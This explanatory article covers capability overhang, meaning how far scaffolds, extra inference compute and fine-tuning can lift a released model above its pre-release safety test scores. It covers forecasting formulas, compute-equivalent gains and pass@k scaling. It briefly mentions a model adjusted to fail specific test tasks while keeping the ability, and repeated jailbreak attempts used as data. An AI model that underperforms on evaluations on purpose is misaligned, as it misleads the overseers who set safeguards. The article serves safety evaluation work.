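# Capability overhang: forecasting how much AI models gain from enhancements after training

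## What capability overhang means and which gap is being forecast

Capability overhang is the gap between the performance an AI model has shown and what it could reach with enhancements, without a new base model. Enhancements include more computing time for each task, better tools and surrounding software, and further training on a narrow subject. All of these cost much less than training a new model.

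The gap matters because developers and regulators base decisions about safeguards largely on tests run before release. Some developers have published safety frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as linking the results of such tests to decisions about building and releasing models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required. A model that stays below a threshold in its tests may cross it a year later because someone has found a better way to use it, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

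### Models, scaffolds and test scores

The models in question are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large set of documents. The result is a base model, which has a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than carry out an instruction. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of instructions properly followed, on people's preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The version customers receive is the released model. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and outsiders can do it too if they have access.

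Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation. A user can choose to use more, for instance by letting the model reason at length before it answers or by sampling many answers and picking one. Most serious work also involves a scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and retries. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a model alone can answer a question or summarise a document, while a harness breaks a large project into a series of tasks that the model can handle.

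Testers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score depends on both the model and its set-up. For example, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers and questions that needed a web search. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks in METR's simplest scaffold, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. The released version's score rose to 38% when METR gave it more tools and added a second, fine-tuned copy that rated eight possible actions at every step and chose the best.

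The last two figures come from the same released model under two set-ups, and the 8-point difference between them was not statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% starting figure is probably too low. Two open-source agent programs scored noticeably lower than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so changing the software can also lower a score. GPT-4 is an old model, so this case illustrates the gap but is not an estimate of its present size.

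Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. In guidelines published the same month, METR (2024) gave three reasons for measuring what a model can do after moderate elicitation effort, rather than testing it as is. Thieves, employees or users of openly published weights may fine-tune the model. The public will try far more prompts than any tester. And a developer could, in principle, have adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks without removing the underlying ability.

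The guidelines also separate spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if, for example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses a task but a little fine-tuning would remove the refusal. The tester should fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure is real. The tester should try in good faith to improve the model's performance during development, then count any failures that remain. METR called these recommendations informed guesses because it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups.

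### Other meanings of "overhang"

The word "overhang" has a longer history in arguments about hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when the software is developed, so one such system would soon become many. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently, while AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* emphasizes how quickly leading laboratories could scale up training if they wanted to and were free to. *Taboo "compute overhang"* criticizes researchers, with some justification, for using several of these definitions at once, and recommends defining the term every time or dropping it. Second Thoughts uses the term more broadly, describing the overhang before ChatGPT as chip factories, graphics processors and digital text waiting for a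 use.

In January 2026, OpenAI gave the phrase "capability overhang" another meaning. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure this gap. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens (fragments of text a model produces while working towards an answer) as the median user. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, describes an overhang between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

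*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a closely related "deployment overhang", in which Anthropic's coding agent could handle more autonomy than it exercises in practice. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), saw OpenAI's talk of a gap as a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks clear product-market fit.

That dispute is about adoption. OpenAI itself notes that comparing heavy users with typical ones does not measure the true ceiling of the tools. A usage gap is the difference between what people ordinarily do with models and what models have been shown to do. The overhang that matters for safety testing is the difference between the tester's score and a higher level of performance that perhaps no one has seen yet.

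Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase in this last sense in March 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). He wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities at release, and so they did not know the full extent of plausible misuse. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* adds that companies hurry to the next model before they have explored the last one, and that by the time a test shows a model has crossed a red line, its untapped capabilities may already be well past it.

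### Inference gain, systems gain and asset gain

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, classifies the sources of such hidden performance. The researchers argue that what they call model-level governance, the practice of testing a model before release and adding safeguards based on the results, works less well the more capability comes from "non-model gains", improvements that do not stem from pre-training or standard post-training.

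Inference gain is the improvement from using more computation when a model is run. Goemans and colleagues point out that it can help a small model match a larger one, within limits, and so narrow the lead of closed models over those with openly published weights. Systems gain comes from what a user builds around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds, or several copies working together. Their main example is Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain, but treating it separately is clearer because fine-tuning changes the weights and a scaffold does not. The "fine-tuning delta" is then the difference in performance before and after further training.

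Asset gain comes from combining a model with restricted data, expertise or equipment that its developers and testers lack. A government might give a model access to undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on enhanced pathogens, or a closed training ground for cyberattacks. In practice, one application can combine several kinds of gain. For example, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities needs a system to recognise them and a large inference budget to search many targets.

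Goemans and colleagues propose forecasting the gap because finding a model's maximum capability through testing has become expensive. It now takes large inference budgets and many scaffolding experiments, and after a model's release, outsiders keep inventing scaffolds that its developer did not think of. If evaluators become less able to find the maximum, it becomes more important to estimate how far they fell short. Goemans and colleagues want researchers to estimate the present gap (a nowcast) and its future growth (a forecast), so that developers and regulators have leading indicators, measurements that change early enough to warn of an approaching threshold. They concede that safety decisions cannot yet rely heavily on such forecasts. They consider inference gain the most promising to forecast, because regularities between computation and performance are emerging. Systems gain is harder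 to extrapolate, though experiments can measure it.

Asset gain is hard even to nowcast, because an evaluator without the classified data cannot run the model with it and so has no baseline from which to project. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state's specialists, whose level of skill is also classified. Evaluators could work with security agencies, but restricted assets differ so much that a result obtained with one is little guide to the next. Goemans and colleagues cite a finding that specialised datasets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would, but this finding cannot be used to estimate the effect of data that nobody outside a government has seen. A forecast of inference and systems gains therefore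 applies to actors without such assets, and may be too low for a few governments.

### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues argue that as the level of generally accessible capability rises, more actors can reach dangerous outcomes, even if the newest models remain the most capable. They are answering the objection that non-model gains may hardly change the risk, because the base model limits what any scaffold or inference budget can achieve. Evidence for that objection is that Big Sleep and other well-known agents ran on models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model remains the key point of control. Goemans and colleagues want other forms of governance to complement model testing, not replace it.

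This is a fair answer on governance, but it leaves much of the forecasting question open, because more people being able to do harm does not show that any given model has a large gap left. METR's results somewhat support the objection: OpenAI's own post-training added about 26 points to GPT-4, while METR's considerable further effort added 8, and that smaller gain is uncertain. Several replies to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* also favour the objection. One commenter guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because developers have used reinforcement learning to draw out the easily accessible abilities. Another notes that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a software-repair benchmark with a bare command line and 74% with a better set-up, but grants that the arrival of reasoning models revealed a real overhang in post-training. These are the judgments of informed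 people in a comment thread, and they conflict with the post's claim that an hour spent on prompting techniques still brings massive returns.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a model's weights contain everything useful. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which a student model, trained on the recorded work of a scaffolded model of the same class, did significantly worse than the scaffolded model. This is because one pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, whereas a scaffold can call the model repeatedly and store the results. Even if each call performs only a trivial lookup, the chain of calls can solve problems as hard as determining whether two points in a network are connected. A single pass of fixed depth cannot do so in general unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

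A larger student, an easier task or a longer chain of written reasoning can eliminate the advantage. A model that already reasons at length may therefore need its scaffold less. Still, the result is evidence that performance does not depend on the weights alone.

### A precise definition

Let P(M, E(t), B) stand for the best score that model M can reach on a given benchmark with the enhancements E available at date t and a budget B. "Best" means the best combination that fits the budget, as some enhancements duplicate each other and others cost too much together. Let S be the score that the tester obtained. Then:

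nowcast = P(M, E(today), B(today)) − S

forecast = P(M, E(t), B(t)) − P(M, E(today), B(today))

The nowcast and the forecast add up to the distance between the test result and what the model could do at the later date. If a tester in March 2024 had stopped at METR's plain scaffold, with S at 30%, METR's best attempt suggests a nowcast of 8 points. This is statistically uncertain, and the true figure may have been higher because METR tried only some techniques. Calculating the forecast would require the score of the same GPT-4 with scaffolds from later years. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain but had no figure for it.

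P today is uncertain because nobody has tried every existing combination, and more elicitation work can reduce that uncertainty. P at a later date is also uncertain because it depends on methods that do not exist yet. A forecaster has to date each improvement by when it became possible. If somebody first applies a 2024 technique to a model in 2026, the improvement belongs to the 2024 nowcast, even though it was first observed in 2026.

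A forecast needs to define the budget as carefully as the enhancements. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that policymakers who leave inference out of their measures risk underestimating a model, and proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computation as a rough substitute. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary write-up connected with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos limit an enhancement's one-off cost to 10% of the cost of the original training, and the increase in inference cost to a hundredfold. They call these numbers very arbitrary, and two techniques on their list exceed the inference limit, at roughly 160 and 200 times. Because the right limit depends on whose budget it is, Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what an actor with given resources could elicit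 over a given period.

Budgets also grow, since the same money tends to buy more computation later. Part of the forecast therefore needs no invention at all, and one can split it:

gain from a larger budget = P(M, E(today), B(t)) − P(M, E(today), B(today))

gain from new methods = P(M, E(t), B(t)) − P(M, E(today), B(t))

### Three trends in one grid

Model and enhancements can each be old or new, and Lifland and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a grid. With 2024 and 2026 as example dates, it looks like this:

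| | Model from 2024 | Model from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhancements from 2024** | Starting point | New model, old enhancements |
| **Enhancements from 2026** | Old model, new enhancements | Both new |

The forecast of capability overhang follows the left-hand column downwards, where the model stays the same and the enhancements improve. Lifland and colleagues care about this trend because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public or stolen, and its users will go on adding enhancements for years. The top row shows the gain from better models alone. The diagonal, from the starting point to the cell where both the model and the enhancements are new, shows the progress that the public sees, because new models generally arrive with the latest tools.

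Subtracting the top row from the diagonal does not isolate overhang if the two kinds of progress interact, and Goemans and colleagues think they do. They write that simple aids help less as models improve, while complex arrangements of agents and tools can help more when the model is highly competent. A scaffold that greatly improves a 2026 model may do little for one from 2024. Someone therefore has to run the old model with the new methods, but few people have a reason to. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* notes that far more research goes into improving the newest models than old ones such as GPT-3 or Llama 2. One of its commenters asks whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current performance with maximum elicitation. Answering that would mean comparing the two cells in the bottom row of the grid.

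Progress in models can also affect the left-hand column. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one model builds a scaffold for a weaker one and repeatedly refines it against validation tasks. The final version is then tested on a hidden test set. The weaker model's weights don't change. If the approach works well, every new model adds to the enhancements available for its predecessors, so a forecast for an old model has to account for how well future models will build scaffolds.

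### Where the measurement starts

Unlike a gap measured from the released model, a gap measured from the base model includes the developer's own post-training. In METR's case, the best result is 33 points above GPT-4's base model and 8 points above the June 2023 release. Only the 8-point gap describes what outsiders added to OpenAI's product.

Base models are also an unreliable baseline. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the difference between pre-trained and post-trained scores depends on the task. It also finds that base models trained with more compute often score lower than those trained with less, while the upper range of post-trained scores rises consistently with compute. Part of a large gain over a base model may therefore come from an unusually low base score.

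The two starting points are not kept separate in the literature. Goemans and colleagues exclude standard post-training from non-model gains, but in their closing recommendations they refer to the difference between "base models and their enhanced states". Lifland and colleagues count instruction tuning as an enhancement, though released models have normally already had it. Adding a gain from their list to a released model's score therefore risks double-counting the developer's work. The same caution applies to their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect as the enhancement.

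Most forecasts should start from the released model, because that is what users, and usually thieves, would have. Tests in the middle of development are an exception, because the developer may still have months of post-training to do. Under METR's guidelines, the gains that a safety margin has to cover include any such improvement before the next round of tests.

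## Expressing gains as extra training compute

Ten extra points on a maths benchmark can represent a very different amount of progress from ten extra points on a general-knowledge benchmark, so forecasters need a common unit to compare enhancements or add them up over time. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Lifland and colleagues used this unit in their forecast but advised others to mostly avoid it.

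### The calculation in four steps

Training compute is a plausible yardstick because, within a family of similar models, more of it fairly reliably brings higher scores. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
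4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

If an enhanced model does as well as an unenhanced model with five times the training compute, the gain is 5. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, explains that a better method shifts the curve to the left on a graph of capability against training compute.

Davidson and colleagues used scores from published papers instead of running their own experiments. These papers rarely include a plain model that scores exactly p*, so the team often had to use a larger plain model that a smaller enhanced model had beaten. This comparison gives a lower bound on the gain.

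One such bound comes from Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who studied mathematical word problems. A version of GPT-3 wrote solutions to 7,500 training problems, and the researchers then fine-tuned the same model as a "verifier" to judge how likely each solution was to be correct. In the test, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) beat a model with 175 billion that was fine-tuned on correct answers but had no verifier. OpenAI trained all its GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio between these two models at 26, which fits a more exact size of 6.7 billion for the smaller one, so the gain is equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute.

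The unit leaves out the computation needed to use the model. Training the verifier took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but each answer then took about 200 times as much as before. An answer from the larger model takes only about 26 times as much computation as one from the smaller model alone, so the small model with its verifier used nearly eight times as much per problem as the large model it beat.

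Where no suitable larger model existed, Davidson and colleagues interpolated. For example, Lightman and colleagues (2023) improved the verifier by changing its training data. Earlier verifiers were trained on whether a solution's final answer was right, which rewarded bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. In the new method, called process supervision, people checked every step of the reasoning. This raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute scored 72% with the old kind of verifier, 20 points more than the smaller model's 52%.

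To convert 8 points into compute, one has to assume that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Eight points are then worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. In general, if R times the compute buys s points and the enhancement adds d points, then:

compute-equivalent gain = R^(d/s)

Process supervision needed very little extra computation but 800,000 human labels. At five seconds each, that is more than a thousand hours of work, which the cost estimates also leave out.

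### What the survey found

Most of the enhancements for which Davidson and colleagues could estimate a gain came out above 5, and several came out above 20. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. Some examples:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer, as a multiple |
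|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one group of language tasks, about 2 on two other benchmarks | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step) | Above 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
| Toolformer (fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates; no clear gain on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
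| LATS (a scaffold that searches through possible actions) | Above 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Verifier | Above 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process supervision, compared with the older verifier | About 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (training to follow instructions) | Above 3,900 in human preference, above 130 on some benchmarks, none on many | 0.3% | 1 |

The compute figures date from when post-training was a small addition to pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that by September 2025 OpenAI was concentrating on scaling up post-training, so the 1% figure is probably out of date for developers' own work.

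The gains vary greatly between benchmarks, even for a single enhancement. Toolformer had access to a translation system but did not translate noticeably better. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated 3,900-fold gain for InstructGPT is too optimistic, because the model was trained directly to satisfy the human preferences that the test measured.

Davidson and colleagues' strangest result concerns Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning its PaLM model on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, so fine-tuning helped as much as increasing training compute at least 67-fold. Extrapolating from PaLM's scores, they estimated the gain at 1,700-fold. Adding majority voting, where the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, raised the estimate to 1,200,000-fold.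 On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, the same two enhancements gave a gain of only 6-fold. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line relationship between scores and the logarithm of compute did not hold.

They had little confidence in any individual figure but thought the figures were informative together. That seems reasonable for the modest claim that cheap methods could often match the gain from a five- or tenfold increase in training compute on a particular benchmark. A forecast needs more reliable figures, because it has to combine them and track the total over time.

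### From a list of methods to a yearly trend

Lifland and colleagues tried to do this for a model whose weights stay the same while enhancements improve. They dated about twenty methods, from solved examples in the prompt (May 2020) to LATS (October 2023), and estimated the total gain available at each date.

Published gains apply to particular benchmarks, so the researchers first reduced each one to estimate the gain on an "average task". For example, they estimated that WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, had a gain of about 20 for answering questions. Since it seemed to help with about two of their five main kinds of task, they reduced this to 20 × 2/5 = 8.

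They then allowed for overlap between methods of the same category by raising the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the larger one. With a power of 1, the gains multiply in full, and with a power of 0, the method with the smaller gain adds nothing. In the prompting category, solved examples had a gain of 26 and chain of thought had a gain of about 3. With a power of 0.5, the combined gain was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

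To combine the five categories, they sorted the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and applied a constant M:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M between 0 and 1, the total never falls below the largest category, and each further category counts for less. At M = 0.6, their preferred value, the trend was for the total to grow tenfold a year. They also gave the growth rate for three other values of M that they thought defensible.

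Their latest category totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for ways of choosing between solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The right-hand column applies their formula to these totals. That column and the yearly growth factors are new calculations that do not appear in their write-up.

| M | Slope, in orders of magnitude a year | Growth per year | Total gain at the latest date |
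|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 times | 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 times | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 times | 45,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 times | 2.4 million |

The highest total is about 2,000 times the lowest, and they differ only in the value of a constant that nobody had measured. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 after weighing a few considerations and checking some combinations by intuition. Combining many methods may be too expensive in practice, which favours a lower value. One result from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of research, favours a higher value. They estimated a gain of about 4 for ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, and about 400 for LATS. Multiplying the two gives 1,600, and the estimate for both methods together was about 1,850, which shows no sign of diminishing returns. But these figures are extrapolated from the difference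 between just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Part of the slope also reflects larger computing budgets, because later methods tended to use more computation per answer. Lifland and colleagues had probably missed many methods too, which would bias the estimate the other way, and they expected the errors to roughly cancel. It is hard to see why the total for fine-tuning data in their table rises from 30 to 134 at an entry they rated as adding nothing to earlier methods.

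*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much lower figure. It reports Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training enhancements improve efficiency by a further factor of 3 each year. That is about half an order of magnitude, slightly below the lowest slope in the table. It also cautions that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023, so there is little history to extrapolate from.

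### Why the unit breaks down

The compute-equivalent gain, R^(d/s), rises steeply as s, the number of points added by scaling, gets smaller. In the process supervision example, 200 times the compute added 20 points, so the enhancement's 8-point improvement gave a gain of about 8. The same improvement would have given a gain of about 70 if scaling had added only 10 points, and 40,000 if it had added 4, though the enhancement would have been equally useful in all three cases. A very large gain can therefore mean that extra training compute helps little with the task, rather than that the enhancement helps a lot.

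If the larger model does worse than the smaller one, the calculation gives a meaningless result. This happened when Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought with newer models. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, a model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion. The calculation produced a gain of 0.05, which would imply that chain of thought was harmful, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

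Published results are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to test a method on benchmarks where it works well, and they are more likely to compare it with a bigger model if the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues could calculate a gain only where a comparison with a bigger model existed.

Gains also depend on the model. The original estimate for chain of thought, above 9, came from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. Scaling had therefore raised PaLM's scores less than it should have, which inflated the gain. With the newer models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on the seven benchmarks other than AQuA, though those tasks were also less mathematical. Some gains grow with scale. For example, small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Other gains shrink with scale, and Lifland and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that GPT-4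 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

On some tasks, enhancements can improve a model only up to a limit. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so its total gain on that task must be worth less than four orders of magnitude of training compute. A trend of one order of magnitude a year would reach that limit in four years. Other enhancements do things that no amount of training compute can. A future GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting on the internet. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agent scaffolds because a model without a scaffold cannot attempt the tasks at all.

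The meaning of "more training compute" becomes unclear over several orders of magnitude. If the developer kept the old training recipe and added chips, compute-equivalent gains would soon become very high. If the developer adjusted the recipe instead, somebody would have to decide which adjustments count.

Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommended that later work focus on raw performance, especially over long periods. They wanted researchers to keep the model fixed, test it with many combinations of enhancements and record the scores. Code for many of the methods was already freely available. These tests would measure the overlap that M represents, using the benchmarks that matter for a particular danger rather than a hypothetical average task.

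### Repairs and alternatives since 2025

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, applied the same unit to models trained to reason at length before answering. It replaced the straight line with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at the top and bottom of the scale, and fitted this to the scores of non-reasoning OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did as well as the curve predicted for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's training compute. Across benchmarks and models, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

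Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of the training from that of thinking longer, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It attributed roughly half of the gain, measured on a multiplicative scale, to each. But extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, so the result depends on how much thinking the tester allows. The analysis also assumes that Claude 3.7 is simply Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. And where the gain is very large, the equivalent training run could not be carried out, because there isn't enough text. Using a sigmoid makes the estimate more sensible near the ends of the scale but solves none of these problems.

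A more thorough fix is to treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) do in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They define f(C) so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. When they compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM, the gain was a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. Other improvements had much the same effect at every size they tested. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also distinguishes advances whose gains depend on compute from those whose gains don't, and tests the distinction on a scaled-down GPT-2.

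Gundlach and colleagues also measured the combined gain from several improvements. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, the measured gain was about two thirds of the predicted one. This supports discounting for overlap, as Lifland and colleagues did, but it is little help in choosing the right value of M, because the improvements were changes to pre-training and the models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters.

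Gundlach and colleagues found that the growth rate depends on the starting point, which is their most important result for forecasters. They considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The gain from these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A trend for post-training could mislead in the same way. It might rise steadily when measured from a bare model of 2020, even if a model released today, which already includes instruction tuning and reasoning training, had little left to gain. Gundlach and colleagues did not study scaffolds or reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet shown how f(C) behaves for post-training enhancements.

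Similar choices affect estimates for whole models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. Its headline figure depends on subjective weights for the levels and covers all progress in methods, not only enhancements to an existing model.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* applies the advice to forecast raw performance. It uses the scores of thousands of post-trained models to estimate, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. The estimate is a sigmoid function of the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, it is 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 42% on GPQA. The method does not convert scores into equivalent compute, so a task on which scaling helps little simply has a flat curve.

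The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended, and the curve kept rising over time. The average error was 2.2 points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points from a much simpler method, a constant that ignores compute.

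The method compares different models instead of following one model as its enhancements improve, and later models may have better pre-training data as well as better post-training. It also tests every model through one standard pipeline, so it cannot measure what a larger inference budget or a better scaffold would add.

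## Gains from spending more compute on each task

Scores often rise smoothly as a model gets more computation per task, so a tester can measure them up to the largest amount available and extrapolate from there. How well this works depends on what the extra computation is used for.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

A user can use more compute on a single attempt. The model then writes out more steps before it answers, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) can run commands, read the error messages and correct its mistakes. Researchers call this serial or sequential scaling because each step builds on earlier ones. The user can also have the model attempt the task many times from scratch, which is called parallel scaling. Models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ, and one may succeed where the others failed. Parallel scaling helps only if someone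 can tell which attempt succeeded.

The usual measure of parallel scaling is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, make 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Each project's own tests showed which attempts worked, so nobody had to choose between them.

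Mathematical word problems have no such tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems from the MATH benchmark within 100 attempts, and to 98.44% within 10,000. But a user has to submit one answer. Brown and colleagues chose it by majority vote or with a reward model, which scores answers much as a verifier does. Over the same range of attempts, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

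Choosing the best of several attempts is still difficult with newer models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt at each of 500 software issues. They solved 76.1% on average, and a perfect judge choosing among the three attempts would have reached 84.4%. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 78.2% as the judge, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain. Because the attempts came from three different models, this result shows how hard it is to choose but doesn't measure how much any one model gains from more inference compute.

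Pass@k therefore matches what an actor could achieve only when answers are easy to check. A hacker can tell whether an exploit gave access to a machine, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof. For most written advice, pass@k is only an upper bound.

The number of attempts also has to be practical. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The check covered only the final answer, so lucky guesses probably account for some of that rise. On CodeContests, where a program has to pass a series of tests, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

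### How pass@k grows

Let p be the chance that a model solves a certain task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. When p is 10%, each further attempt reduces the remaining chance of failure by a tenth. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and the average of (1 − p)^k depends on how p varies between them, so a model with the same single-attempt score on two benchmarks can gain very different amounts from more attempts.

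Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts on each of two benchmarks. On the first, every task has the same chance p = 10% of being solved in a single attempt. On the second, p varies between tasks and follows a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which has the same mean but puts many tasks close to zero and a few well above 10%.

| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 10% | p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
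|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 93% |

For a Beta(α, β) distribution, the average failure rate after k attempts is:

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the expression approaches a constant times k^(−α). In the example it is about 2.06/√k, so a user needs four times as many attempts to halve the remaining failures. The model soon solves the easier tasks, leaving those with a tiny p. In this distribution, 23% of tasks have a p below 1%, and 7% have a p below 0.1%.

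Brown and colleagues had found by fitting curves that pass@k often follows a power law of this sort. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used Brown and colleagues' data on 128 MATH problems and data from repeated attempts to "jailbreak" models, that is, to get them to comply with requests they are trained to refuse. Failures fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem or prompt, and the power law appeared only in the average across them. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, for large k, failures fall as k^(−b) if the number of tasks with success probability near p scales as p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, and that the converse holds under mild assumptions.

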